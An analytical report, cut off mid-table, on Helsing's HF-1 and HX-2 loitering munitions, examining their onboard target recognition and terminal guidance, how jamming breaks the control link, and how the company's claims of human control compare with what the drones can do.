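# Human control and onboard autonomy in Helsing's strike drones

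## What are Helsing's strike drones, and why is human control in question?

Helsing is a German defence company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) for weapons and builds its own drones. Gundbert Scherf, Niklas Köhler and Torsten Reil founded it in Munich in 2021, and by September 2025 it had more than 900 staff, according to Helsing's *Fact sheet* (2025). Its two strike drones, the HF-1 and the HX-2, are one-way attack drones, which are small unmanned aircraft that carry a warhead into a target and are destroyed with it. Armed forces also call these loitering munitions. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) describes loitering munitions as weapons that can stay in the air over an area, searching for targets, until a human operator decides whether to authorise a strike.

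Helsing's software can navigate a strike drone, pick out objects in the camera image and steer the final dive. The company says that a human always decides whether to attack. But if enemy jamming cuts the operator off after they have approved an attack, the drone can still finish it, and it is debatable whether a human still controls the weapon at that point.

### The HF-1 and the HX-2

Helsing started with software for other companies' equipment and came to drones through the war in Ukraine. Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe* reports that at a press day in July 2025, Helsing's managers said they had first helped Ukraine process satellite radar images and then looked at ways to correct artillery fire. Their Ukrainian partners told them it was more important to have a strike drone that could cope with heavy jamming and reach 40 to 100 km, beyond the range of ordinary artillery.

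Helsing developed the HF-1 in response to that request. The Ukrainian manufacturer Terminal Autonomy supplied an existing flying-wing airframe, and Helsing added its own electronics and AI. The HX-2, which Helsing unveiled in December 2024, runs the same software but is entirely the company's own design. Its two sets of wings, arranged in an X, and four electric motors at the tail allow sharper manoeuvres than the HF-1's wing does.

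Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* gives the HX-2's weight as 12 kg, with a payload of up to 4 kg, a range of 100 km and a top speed of 220 km/h in the final approach. The payload can be an anti-tank, anti-structure or multi-purpose warhead. Ukrinform reported a range of 120 km and a top speed of 250 km/h from the same press day, and Shephard Media's *Details revealed on new UAS munition destined for Ukraine* lists a 4.5 kg warhead. The lower figures are safer because Helsing's launch release gives a range of up to 100 km, and Fiorenza, in *Ukraine conflict*, took the 220 km/h from the company's website. Ukrinform gives the cruising speed as 80 to 90 km/h, so a flight to a target 80 km away takes about an hour and ends with a dive lasting a few seconds.

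Calibre Defence lists three separate software functions that set the HX-2 apart from a drone that a pilot steers for the whole flight. One finds the drone's position without satellites. Another keeps the drone on its target during the last part of the flight, even if the connection to the ground station fails. The third is automatic target recognition, which detects objects in the camera image and classifies them, for example as a tank or a truck. All three are part of Altra, Helsing's reconnaissance and control software, which also lets one operator direct several drones at once.

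### Who has them

Ukraine is the only country known to use either drone in combat. It contracted for 4,000 HF-1s in 2024, and Helsing had delivered 1,950 by July 2025. HX-2s were then to make up the rest of that contract, according to a German Defence Ministry presentation of November 2025 that Bloomberg saw and the Kyiv Post summarised. Helsing says the contract provided for the switch from the beginning. A separate order for 6,000 HX-2s came in February 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that an undisclosed international donor was paying for it, while DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) reports that the German government funds Helsing's deliveries.

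In January 2026, Helsing (2026) stated that Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for frontline use and was receiving several hundred a month. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* that by October a defence industry source was speaking of thousands of Ukrainian missions over the previous year. The source is unnamed, so the number deserves some caution.

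According to the Kyiv Post, the ministry presentation stated that both models lacked the AI components for mid-flight guidance, final-phase guidance and finding targets by camera. Without those components, a drone could hardly complete an attack by itself, and the question of human control would be theoretical. Helsing said that it did not know of the presentation and rejected many of its findings, and the ministry said that its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the document. Whether or not the drones lacked these functions in 2025, a Ukrainian crew that DW visited near Pokrovsk in 2026 described them as working. The software picks out a target, the pilot confirms it, and the drone flies on autonomously.

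The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, are testing the HX-2 but have not yet put it into service. They signed a contract with Helsing in February 2026. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* puts the first order at 4,300 drones, but according to Resilience Media, officials had blacked out the quantity in the procurement papers that the Financial Times obtained. At its test centre in Meppen, the Bundeswehr fired HX-2s with live warheads in the week of 9 November 2026. The procurement office announced that the drone had passed but did not disclose the number of shots or the hit rate.

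Those trials covered the approach to the target and the effect of the warhead. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), which carries the office's text, does not mention jamming or a lost connection. The HX-2 is still undergoing overall qualification. Until it passes, the German parliament allows firm orders only for the munitions used up in the tests, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The Bundeswehr expects the first deliveries for training before the end of 2026 and plans to equip its brigade in Lithuania from 2027. Britain and France have also tested the drone.

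### Why the link fails near the target

A pilot usually flies a one-way attack drone by video. A camera in the drone's nose sends pictures to a screen on the ground, and the pilot sends commands back by radio. This two-way connection is called the control link. While it works, the pilot can see what the drone is about to hit and steer away at the last moment, for example if a civilian car pulls up next to the target.

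Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies a receiver uses, until the noise drowns out the wanted signal. Its success depends largely on distance, because in open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the operator's antenna is 40 km behind the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 km ahead of it, the noise arrives 1,600 times stronger than the commands. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency reduce the jammer's advantage. But the commands get weaker as the drone flies towards its target, and armies put their jammers close to the things they want to protect.

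The drone sends video the other way, to a receiver far from that jammer, but this kind of radio link needs a nearly straight path. Over flat ground, an antenna on a 10 m mast can reach a drone flying at 300 m out to about 84 km, but a drone at 10 m only out to about 26 km. A drone diving on a target 60 km from the antenna loses its direct link at a height of roughly 130 m, even without jamming, so it needs a relay to keep sending video below that height. Hills and trees can block the path earlier.

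Reports from the front are consistent with this. Simon Brünjes, then Helsing's sales chief, told Ukrinform that satellite positioning or radio signals fail completely in some zones in Ukraine, and the same article mentions loss of contact near the target. Militarnyi's *Bloomberg: Ukraine and Germany Suspend HX-2 Drone Orders* cites three sources who said that Russian jamming near the front line had repeatedly interrupted communication between Helsing's drones and their operators. The crew commander whom DW met called the HX-2 vulnerable to electronic warfare (jamming and related techniques), "like most drones". These accounts are testimony rather than measurements, but they come from Helsing's side as well as from users.

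### Two kinds of jamming

Satellite navigation uses separate radio signals from the control link. GPS and similar systems give the drone its position but carry no pictures or orders. Their signals come from satellites some 20,000 km up and are very faint on arrival, which makes them easy to jam. An enemy can block either satellite navigation or the control link while the other still works.

Losing satellite navigation and losing the control link affect human control differently. A drone without satellite navigation may stray, but its operator can still watch the video and call off an attack. The HX-2 can also navigate without satellites, using a downward-facing camera to compare hundreds of terrain features with a map stored on board. If the control link fails, nobody on the ground can see the video or stop the drone, even if it can still locate itself to the metre.

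Helsing's claims about jamming often concern satellite navigation alone. According to *Germany sends more UAVs to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2025), the company said that Ukraine had certified the HF-1 as "resistant to global positioning system (GPS) jamming". In the autumn of 2026, Helsing reported a "100% strike rate" for the HX-2 after three weeks of tests in Portugal, where jamming blocked satellite navigation completely, up to and including the strike. That is a demanding test of navigation and aiming, but it does not show whether the operators kept their connection to the drones.

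Helsing has also made broader claims. Its launch release (Helsing, 2024) promised "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance", and material it gave to the defence publisher Janes called the HX-2 "immune" to electronic warfare. Janes took this to mean that the drone could still search for, identify and engage targets after losing the connection to its operator. That would go well beyond navigating without GPS, though Helsing says the drone is technically capable of more than the company permits it to do.

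### Confirmation, terminal guidance and the loop

Köhler described the normal course of an attack in a briefing covered by the German defence outlet Hartpunkt and translated in UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. Someone reports a target, with coordinates and a short description. The operator orders the launch, and the drone flies to the area and locates the reported object by itself. After the operator checks that it is the right object, the drone attacks autonomously.

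The operator's check is the confirmation, in which they approve the target on the screen as the one to attack. Suppose the report described a tank at the edge of a wood. The software marks a vehicle there, and the operator looks at the picture, agrees that it is the tank, and approves the target.

Terminal guidance is the steering from the moment the drone locks onto a target until impact. If a targeted tank drives off during the dive, terminal guidance shifts the aim to follow it. Köhler singled out the last three seconds, when the drone must correct for wind, the target's movement and its own speed at once. At 220 km/h, the drone covers about 180 m in that time.

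"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe two degrees of human control over a machine. With a human in the loop, the machine attacks nothing until that person approves. For example, a drone circles above a truck until the operator says yes. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless someone stops it. An example is an air-defence gun that fires at incoming rockets automatically while a supervisor sits beside a stop button.

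Writers on the HX-2 use both "in the loop" and "on the loop". The Hartpunkt briefing describes an operator "on the loop", but the attack sequence it sets out requires the operator's confirmation, which puts the operator in the loop by the definitions above. Calibre Defence writes "human-in-the-loop", and Meta-Defense (2025) describes an operator "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. Part of the confusion may come from applying one label to the whole attack. Before confirmation, the operator is in the loop. During the dive, the operator would be on the loop if they had a working link and a means of aborting, but is neither in nor on the loop once the link is lost.

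Ukrinform reports that once an operator has authorised a strike on a locked target, Helsing's drones in Ukraine can already carry it out even if they lose contact. An artillery gunner cannot recall a shell either, and is still plainly the one who fired it, but a shell does not follow a moving vehicle. The drone keeps processing images when no human is watching any longer, and where it strikes depends on whether the software is still following the object the operator approved. This raises the question of who controls the attack after contact is lost.

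## What has Helsing said about who decides to use lethal force?

Helsing's managers have consistently said that people, not machines, decide whether to attack. But their wording has varied, and some versions would allow a drone to do things that others rule out.

### The ethics text

The oldest statement is probably an undated text on ethics on Helsing's website, next to a passage that still mentions the company's "young age". Helsing writes there that democracies must be thoughtful about how they develop and use military AI, and that it has guidelines for choosing which countries to work with. It treats the idea of a human in the loop as "well established", but says that in practice the person may not check the AI's work properly. In the company's experience, this depends on how much the person has to attend to at once, how reliable the AI seems, how tired the person is and how well the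 screen is designed.

Suppose the software has correctly marked 50 military vehicles. An operator at the end of a long shift will probably expect the 51st to be right too, and may approve it after a glance. The operator was in the loop, because the drone waited for approval, but would have missed a mistake by the software. Helsing writes that it has to build solutions to such problems "on a daily basis", but doesn't describe any. One solution would be to limit how many targets an operator handles in an hour.

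Helsing writes that democracies should have "control over the ethical decisions and trade-offs involved", but the text does not say that a human must approve every attack. Taken literally, the quoted phrase means that the customer government makes the final decision on how much a weapon may do by itself.

Helsing also describes regular ethics workshops, in which staff practise weighing competing considerations in particular cases, so that they have thought about difficult cases before they come up. According to Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, the workshops are company-wide, but the co-founders make the final decision on which countries to supply. The workshops may well influence how engineers think about their work, but Helsing does not claim that they can block a product or a function.

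In spring 2025, Helsing promised on its home page to develop military technology "with the highest ethical standards", but the page included no rule on lethal force.

### The launch of the HX-2

When Helsing announced the HX-2 on 2 December 2024, Scherf said in the press release that the drone provided autonomy "while retaining full human control and oversight". He added that electronic warfare had threatened to erode "the ability to act", and that Helsing was giving this ability back to operators. The German version of the release, Helsing's *Masse und Präzision* (2024), also promises full control and oversight, but says that Helsing is giving operators back "die Kontrolle" (control) rather than the ability to act.

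The English sentence describes the drone more accurately. Terminal guidance restores the operator's ability to act, because an attack they have ordered still reaches its target despite the jamming, but not their control, because they still cannot see the video or call the drone off. Once the link has failed, "full" control and oversight is hard to defend in either language, unless Scherf meant only control over the decision to attack.

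Helsing's product description of the HX-2 is more guarded. The weapons database ArmsNet gives the key sentence as "A human operator stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions." Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing involved in British Army's ASGARD project* attributes the text to Helsing. The company made the same promise at the launch, when New Atlas' *Munitions carrying HX-2 "x-wing" AI strike drone* quoted it on "critical decisions", and MilitaryLeak's *German Armed Forces Embraces Autonomous Strike with AI-Powered HX-2 Loitering Munitions* repeated it in July 2025.

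Just before that sentence, the description says the HX-2 can "search for, re-identify and engage targets even without a signal". The two claims are hard to reconcile, because an operator without a signal can neither approve an attack nor stop one. Both can be true only if the operator makes every critical decision either before the signal fails or after it returns.

The description does not define "critical decision", and a lot depends on what counts as one. If it means approving a particular target on the screen, the drone may only finish an attack that the operator has already confirmed. If it means ordering the launch, the drone could find and hit a vehicle that nobody had looked at without contradicting Helsing's statement. Janes thought the drone was capable of such an attack, but that does not mean it is permitted to carry one out. The description also mentions working without "a continuous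 data connection", which could mean only that the drone searches during a break in the link and asks for approval once the link is back.

### Statements in 2025

At the press day in July 2025, Scherf complained that Europeans discussed military AI too cautiously. Ukrinform quoted him as saying that restraint without the ability to act was "nothing more than weakness". Janes reported that Brünjes, the sales chief, listed automatic target recognition among the HX-2's functions but said Ukraine would not use it, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens.

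Switching off target recognition would be a stricter limit than keeping a human in the loop, because the pilot would have to find the target instead of approving one that the software had marked. But Brünjes was describing Ukraine's choice about a function that the drone has, and Ukraine could choose differently later. The crew that DW visited in 2026 described software that picks out a target for the pilot to confirm. Either Ukraine had changed its practice by then, or Brünjes had meant that only attacks without confirmation were switched off.

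In September 2025, Helsing and the Danish software company Systematic announced that they would work together on drone swarms. Helsing's *Europe's tech leaders join forces for sovereign control of drone swarms* (2025) describes a swarm as drones that communicate and coordinate among themselves during a mission, and reports that military experts see this as the next step in battlefield autonomy. In *DSEI 2025*, Rozouvan (2025) gives the partnership's main aim as "less operators and more drones".

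At the HX-2's launch, Helsing promised that one person could control a swarm. That person could still approve every target, but would have less time for each. If ten drones reach their targets within the same minute, one operator has six seconds per target. The drones could circle while they wait, but this would drain their batteries and increase the risk that the enemy shoots them down. Helsing warns about such operator overload in its ethics text, and its plans for swarms would make it more common.

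### Statements in 2026

Early in 2026, before the German parliament had approved the purchase of the HX-2, the news magazine Der Spiegel interviewed Scherf and asked him about criticism of AI weapons. osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Demands Europe‑Only NATO Armaments for the Eastern Front* quotes his reply in English: "We do not build autonomous killer machines" and "No machine in our system makes any decision". He said that AI automates reconnaissance, so soldiers no longer have to go through footage frame by frame and are free to make decisions. He also claimed that this makes targeting more precise than people achieve under pressure. He said many of his employees came from outside the defence industry and wanted to be able to stand behind their products morally.

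These quotations are translations, so their exact wording should not be given too much weight. Taken literally, the claim that no machine makes any decision is wrong, because the HX-2's software decides whether an object is a tank or a truck, which object matches the reported target and how to correct the dive. Scherf presumably meant the decision to attack. Even that narrower claim is hard to reconcile with a test that Ukrinform described after the 2025 press day, in which Helsing's AI for combat aircraft made all the decisions about manoeuvring and engaging targets. That test was of a different product from the HX-2.

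At Enforce Tac 2026, a security trade fair in Nuremberg, Helsing's representatives stressed human-in-the-loop control, according to *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026). They described an approach in which AI automates parts of the work from reconnaissance to strike, while human operators keep the authority to attack.

They had brought a simulator that trains people to operate the HX-2. Trainees can practise under heavy jamming and in poor visibility, and review their decisions afterwards. The simulator is also meant to teach them the system's limitations, which partly answers the worry in the ethics text, because operators who have seen the software make mistakes are more likely to check its work. Barone adds that the controls offer several autonomy modes, from highly assisted to more manual, but does not say whether the drone needs the operator's approval in all of them.

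Helsing made its most specific commitment on 11 November 2026, when it launched Clarity, software that combines data from drones, satellites and other sources to find targets. Clarity is separate from the HX-2. According to *Helsing Clarity aims to 'connect what is seen to what is struck'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Helsing said that an operator checks the evidence, decides on each target individually and must approve before any target data go to a weapon. The software nominates a target only if independent sources agree, confidence is high and an operator confirms. It records every decision with the name of the person who made it. Helsing did not disclose whether any armed force uses Clarity yet.

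But an operator using Clarity gives approval before the drone is near the target. If the operator authorises an attack on an army truck 80 km away, civilians may be standing around the truck by the time an HX-2 arrives. Somebody would have to look at the drone's video to notice them, and Helsing's commitments for Clarity do not cover that second check.

### What each wording would require

Descriptions of human control do not always match the procedure. Köhler's briefing described the operator as "on the loop" even though the drone had to wait for approval. UAS Vision's translation also states that the HX-2 can complete missions "even without human input". Under that procedure, this can only mean that no pilot has to steer.

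The table shows what each wording would demand of the drone if Helsing kept to it strictly.

| Wording | What the drone needs | If the link fails after approval | If nobody has approved the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A block on attacking until approval arrives | It may attack | It must not attack |
| Human on the loop | A working link and an abort command until impact | It must break off | It may attack while the operator can still stop it |
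| "Full human control and oversight" | A working link with video until impact | It must break off, unless "control" covers only the decision to attack | It must not attack |
| "In or on the loop for all critical decisions" | Depends on which decisions are critical | It may attack if no critical decision remains | It may attack while the operator can still stop it |
| "No machine makes any decision", if this means decisions to attack | A block on attacking until approval arrives | It may attack | It must not attack |

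All five statements can be true at once while the link works, provided the operator approves each target and can call the drone off until impact. If the link fails during the dive, Helsing can still say that a human was in the loop and that no machine decided to attack, but not that a human is on the loop or overseeing the drone.

Helsing's statements differ most on whether the HX-2 may attack targets that nobody has approved. If Helsing changed the software so that the drone attacked anything it recognised as a tank unless the operator objected within ten seconds, the change would contradict what Scherf told Der Spiegel and what the company's representatives said in Nuremberg. It would not contradict the product description, because an operator who can object is on the loop. Nothing in Köhler's account suggests that Helsing plans such a change.

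None of the wordings specifies how long an operator's approval lasts. Köhler said that if a vehicle's crew hid it behind smoke, a future version of the drone could break off its dive and attack again once the smoke had cleared. If the link to the operator had failed by then, the drone would have to find the vehicle again and attack under the approval given before the first attempt.

### Whether anything binds the company

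None of these statements refers to a written policy, an ethics board, an outside audit or a contract clause that would oblige Helsing to keep a human decision before every attack. Helsing's ethics text says that its technology should be "auditable" and that its internal ethics processes must be transparent and standardised, but it names no auditor and does not describe the processes. The 12 headlines from September 2025 to June 2026 on Helsing's *Latest News* page are mostly about products, partnerships and new sites, and none mentions an ethics policy, board or audit. The public statements alone would not stop Helsing from changing its position, but the company may have internal rules that it has not published. Its contracts may also contain such a clause, since governments keep much of what they agree with arms manufacturers confidential.

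Calibre Defence reports that Helsing could technically let the AI decide whether to attack, but that it currently leaves this decision to humans for ethical reasons, and that Western armed forces also demand that humans make it.

That demand may weaken. Eckert's *Autonome Waffen* (2026) reports that the German government considers it possible in principle to use weapons without human involvement. The government has also promised to keep humans in control, but Monroy's *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law* (2026) describes a legal opinion from the German parliament's own experts that casts doubt on this promise. Customers may also have a say in how the software works. With Clarity, at least, they keep authority over the AI models they deploy and how the system runs, according to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets*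 (2026).

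## How does the drone recognise and follow a target by itself?

The drone's software does much of the targeting before an operator confirms a target, and it carries out the rest of the attack afterwards. Helsing describes four onboard functions, each of which takes over something that the pilot of an ordinary video-guided drone does by eye.

| Function | What the software decides | What a pilot would otherwise do |
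|---|---|---|
| Navigation by map | Where the drone is | Compare landmarks in the video with a map |
| Automatic target recognition | Whether the picture contains an object of interest, and of what kind | Search the video |
| Re-identification | Whether an object is the same one as before | Remember the object and spot it again |
| Tracking in the final dive | Where the target is from moment to moment, and how to steer towards it | Fly by hand until impact |

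### Navigation by map

The drone works out its position by matching the ground with a stored map. Brünjes compared this to a walker who sees two mountains, finds both on a map and works out their own position, according to Ukrinform. The method uses no radio signal, so jamming cannot disturb it, but the camera has to see the ground.

The crew that DW accompanied near Pokrovsk chose its flight day based on the forecast for wind, rain and cloud. The sky clouded over anyway, and the crew broke off the mission after the pilot had trouble navigating. DW doesn't explain how the clouds caused the trouble, but low cloud or poor light would leave the software with little to compare.

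An error in the drone's estimate of its own position can also mislead the operator. Suppose a reconnaissance drone reports an army truck beside a farmhouse, and the HX-2 is 800 m from where its software places it. The HX-2 may find a different truck beside a different farmhouse. The image would match the report, and the operator may confirm a farmer's truck as the target.

### Automatic target recognition

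Recognition software of this kind learns from large numbers of pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. In a new picture, it marks each object it finds, assigns it to a class such as "tank" or "truck", and scores how well it fits that class. The operator sees only marks that score above a threshold chosen by people. Lowering the threshold reveals more tanks under camouflage nets, but also causes more tractors to be marked by mistake. The people who set it therefore influence what the operator will be asked to approve, long before the flight.

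Calibre Defence reports that Helsing's software also compares objects with their context, but does not explain what counts as context. It might include the time of day, other vehicles nearby or the description in the target report.

Altra, the wider software that the drone is part of, identifies objects and, according to Barone, also recommends attacks. This leaves the operator with less to search for, but the operator may trust the recommendations too readily. Helsing promotes the time saved. Its product director, Maxwell Adams, told Janes that missions could run ten times faster than when one operator flies one drone and goes through the pictures afterwards.

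### Re-identification

A drone can lose sight of a vehicle when it turns or when the vehicle drives under trees. Re-identification is meant to find that vehicle again. Helsing's system combines the time, direction of movement, coordinates and the object's appearance, according to Ukrinform.

For example, the drone sees a truck driving east at 30 km/h and then loses sight of it for two minutes. If the truck keeps to that speed, it can be at most 1 km from where the drone last saw it, so the software can rule out every truck farther away. It can then compare the remaining trucks with the original by colour, shape and load. If three green trucks of the same model are driving east within that kilometre, the software may have little left to tell them apart by.

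Civilian research treats finding one particular object as a separate problem from recognition. *Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (Barisic Kulas, Petric and Bogdan, 2025) describes a drone that searches the sea for a specific vessel without satellite navigation. Its software first detects every vessel in view, then compares image features and colours to determine whether any of them is the target. Even if the first step correctly marks every boat in a bay, the second could still pick the wrong one.

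Sirma, Plastropoulos and colleagues, who developed a tracking system for drones in disaster zones, list what makes it hard to keep identifying the same object: the drone's own motion, dust, debris, obstructions, changes in apparent size and abrupt scene changes. All of these also occur on a battlefield.

### The final dive

Once the drone has locked onto a target, the software only has to find the same object in each new picture and keep steering towards it. Brünjes said that the lock holds despite electronic warfare, which is plausible because radio noise does not affect a camera.

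Köhler considers the last three seconds decisive. The drone can correct mistakes during the approach, but in the dive a single mistake is enough to send it into the ground, according to UAS Vision. The drone flies fastest in the dive, and the wind near the ground differs from the wind at 100 or 300 m. In three seconds, a truck driving at 40 km/h moves 33 m, and a crosswind of 5 m/s can carry an uncorrected drone 15 m sideways. The target's appearance also changes quickly. At 18 m, the truck looks ten times as wide as at 180 m.

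Smoke can defeat the tracking. Köhler said that if a vehicle's crew sees the drone coming and fires smoke grenades, the drone can no longer correct for the vehicle's movements and will miss. Its warhead will still land near where the vehicle was last visible.

He also wants future software to pick a tank's weakest point and choose the angle of attack to suit. The software's choice could then affect bystanders, because the direction of the dive determines what the drone might hit if it overshoots. An operator who confirms the tank as the target would not necessarily know which side the drone would attack from.

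Helsing trains this steering largely in simulation. Köhler said that the company had used up about 30 drones a week for roughly two years, which makes some 3,100 flights. These flights mainly supplied data for a simulator. He estimated that calibrating a system for a wide range of conditions requires 3,000 to 4,000 test flights, which would take years in the field. A simulator can repeat the same dive with the wind from every direction, but it covers only the conditions that its developers have thought to include. Köhler's figures are for flying, and he gave none for how Helsing tests target recognition.

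Brünjes also listed "self-learning" among the drone's abilities, according to Fiorenza. The drone explodes at the end of its flight and cannot learn much from its own attack, so the learning presumably takes place at Helsing, between software versions. Each new version could recognise objects better or worse than the last, and operators would have to find out what had changed.

### Class, individual and status

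Recognising a tank, picking out a particular tank and deciding whether it may be attacked are three different judgements. The first depends on features that all tanks share, such as tracks, a turret and a gun. The second depends on what sets one tank apart from others, such as its position, its markings or a missing side plate. The third depends on facts that a picture may not show.

A Ukrainian commander with the call sign Black described this gap to DW from experience. He said the HX-2 can find targets independently, but "it still can't tell if a target has already been destroyed or not". Software that labels a burnt-out tank "tank" has classified it correctly. Better recognition could make the problem worse, because software trained to recognise tanks despite mud, damage and camouflage will also recognise more wrecks.

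Attacking a wreck mostly wastes a drone, although people may be sheltering beside it or recovering the dead. Other mistakes about a target's status are more serious. A crew may have climbed out to surrender, a truck may be carrying wounded soldiers, or an army may have lent a vehicle to villagers to move furniture. In each case the software could identify the type of vehicle correctly and follow the right one, and the attack could still be wrong. A human may not be able to judge the target's status from a small video image either, but can ask the reconnaissance crew, wait, or call off the attack.

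Military engineers also distinguish several tasks. The title of the European Defence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Automatic Detection Recognition, Identification (DRI) and Tracking* names four. In military usage, detection usually means noticing that something is there, recognition means telling a tank from a truck, and identification means telling one model of tank from another, but none of these establishes whether the crew has surrendered.

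### The claim of 99.9% accuracy

Ukrinform reported from the press day that the drone can find the same target again with 99.9% accuracy. In February 2025, Helsing had announced plans to supply Ukraine with 6,000 HX-2s. If each of them re-identified a target once, and every error meant choosing the wrong object, about six would settle on the wrong one:

6,000 × 0.001 = 6

A drone may lose its target and find it again several times in one flight. If each drone re-identified its target ten times, with the same chance of error each time, about 60 of the 6,000 drones would make at least one mistake. An operator who is still connected could notice some of these mistakes.

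The number could also be lower than six, because "accuracy" may cover two kinds of error. The drone can fail to find its target and have nothing to attack, or it can mistake another vehicle for it. Only the second error endangers whoever is in that other vehicle, and a single percentage does not show how many errors are of each kind.

Ukrinform gives no test conditions, such as how many similar vehicles were in view or how long the interruption lasted. Finding a tank again is easy on a test range where the only other vehicles are two vans. It is much harder in a column of identical trucks 30 m apart, where time and direction are almost useless, and so are coordinates if the drone knows its position only to within 50 m. A longer interruption also makes the task harder, because a vehicle that has been out of sight for ten minutes could be in many more places than one that vanished for five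 seconds.

Fog and smoke hide the details that distinguish one vehicle from another. Decoys are built to look like real vehicles, and a motionless dummy behaves just like a parked tank. A rate measured on clear days without decoys would be a poor guide to performance on a front line where both sides use them.

Helsing would need about 3,000 faultless trials to be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 0.1%, because software that was wrong once in 1,000 attempts would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 3,000 without a mistake (0.999 to the power of 3,000). That is nearly as many trials as all the flights Köhler described, and many of those flights tested other things. The error-rate figure more probably comes from recorded video or simulation than from flights, if it comes from a systematic test at all.

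It would be unwise to treat the 99.9% figure as exact, because another number from the same press day is not credible. Ukrinform quotes Brünjes as saying that the drone's navigation processes "hundreds of terabits per second". Uncompressed 4K video at 60 frames per second comes to about 12 gigabits per second, so even 100 terabits per second would equal more than 8,000 such streams, too many for a 12 kg drone to process. Brünjes may have misspoken, or the reporter may have misheard him.

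### Results from the front and from test ranges

Accounts of a November 2025 German Defence Ministry presentation differ on how many of the promised AI components were missing from the drones. In the Kyiv Post's version, both models lacked all of them. Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) reports only that the drones did not have all the features installed. Kutielieva and Balachuk (2026), in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, likewise write that "some" components were missing from the HX-2. All three articles summarise the same Bloomberg report. The weaker version is safer, and it leaves open the possibility that the drones could already follow a target in the dive but not yet find one.

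On the day of the Bloomberg report, Helsing replied that the HX-2 had hit at or close to 100% of its targets in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Its public statement did not mention the missing components.

A Ukrainian document sent to the German ministry recorded much poorer results at the front. The HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 cases, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarises an investigation by the newspaper Die Welt. The document cited unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and rigid controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Russian air defences were mostly not to blame. Europarabct carries a POLITICO report that lists much the same causes, and Defence24 also gives 5 out of 14. All three probably draw on the same data, so they should not count as separate confirmations. With only 14 flights, the true hit rate could plausibly have been between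 about 16% and 61%.

"Limited ability to acquire targets" is the nearest thing to evidence about recognition in these reports. It could mean that the software missed vehicles, or that the camera's picture was too poor for the operator to find them. Neither reading implies that the drone attacked the wrong target.

Trials away from the front went better. In December 2025, Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier, said the HX-2 and a competing drone had a hit probability above 90%, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet. In a US Army exercise in Lithuania in 2026, 15 of 17 HX-2s hit and two narrowly missed, UNITED24 Media reported, citing Axios. Helsing's trials in Portugal that autumn included moving targets. These results are good evidence that the terminal guidance works under test conditions.

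A hit rate, however, reflects the launch, the navigation, the video, the operator's choice and the dive together, so it does not measure recognition alone. If every vehicle on a range is a permitted target, the trial cannot show how often the software would have marked a civilian vehicle such as a school bus. A drone's terminal guidance can also work correctly while it follows and hits the wrong truck. Judging recognition requires knowing how many objects the software marked, how many of those marks were wrong, and how often an operator rejected them. Neither Helsing nor its customers have published such figures.

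Reports from Ukrainian users are more favourable than the 5 out of 14, but they have the same limitation. A sergeant told DW that the older HF-1 had hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk, after a poor start that Helsing corrected. Soldiers of the 59th Brigade claim that about 80% of their HX-2s hit, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, but the claim comes from a UNITED24 Media video and should carry little weight. Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment.

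### Whether Ukraine uses automatic recognition

In July 2025, Brünjes said that Ukraine would not use automatic target recognition because of civilian sites such as kindergartens. Even if the software correctly recognises an army truck, that is not enough to decide whether to strike it, because the truck may be parked outside a kindergarten.

By 2026, Black's crew was nevertheless working with software that proposed targets, although he told DW that they normally fly to a target reconnaissance drone pilots have pointed out. The crew was testing the drone near Pokrovsk in March. That month, Barone reported that Helsing said Ukrainian forces had used its software for target recognition, although this may refer to Altra as a whole rather than to the drone.

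Ukraine may have changed its mind. The ministry's November 2025 presentation is consistent with this, because a function that Ukraine did not want in July could well have been absent from the drones in the autumn. The testers would then have been right to call it missing, and Helsing would have had a reason to leave it out. But this would not explain why terminal guidance was also on the list of promised components.

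Another possibility is that Brünjes meant something narrower. Ukrinform, reporting from the same press day, quotes him as saying that Helsing was not giving Ukrainian forces the ability to let a drone find and strike a target after losing contact. He gave a similar reason, that the drones were flying over Ukrainian territory and the company wanted to keep them under human control. If he meant the same restriction both times, Ukraine had ruled out only attacks without confirmation, not software that proposes targets. It is unclear from the published accounts which explanation is right. Black describes one crew's practice, and other Ukrainian units may use the drone differently.

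## What does the drone do when the control link is lost?

The HX-2's response to losing its control link depends mainly on whether the operator has already confirmed the target. At the press day in July 2025, Brünjes said that a drone that loses contact flies back to the last point where it had a connection, according to Ukrinform. The same article reports that if the operator has already authorised the strike, the drone can complete it even if contact fails near the target.

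A drone that loses its control link could turn back, finish a strike that a human has already approved, or choose and attack a target that no human has approved. Brünjes said Helsing did not allow the third option in Ukraine.

### From target report to impact

For example, a reconnaissance drone might spot an army truck loaded with ammunition beside a wood 60 km from the operator's antenna. The HX-2 would need about 42 minutes to fly there at 85 km/h. The table shows how the attack would proceed, based on UAS Vision's translation of the sequence Köhler described.

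| Stage | What the drone does | If the control link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target report and launch | Receives the coordinates and description, then takes off on command | The crew has to reconnect before launching |
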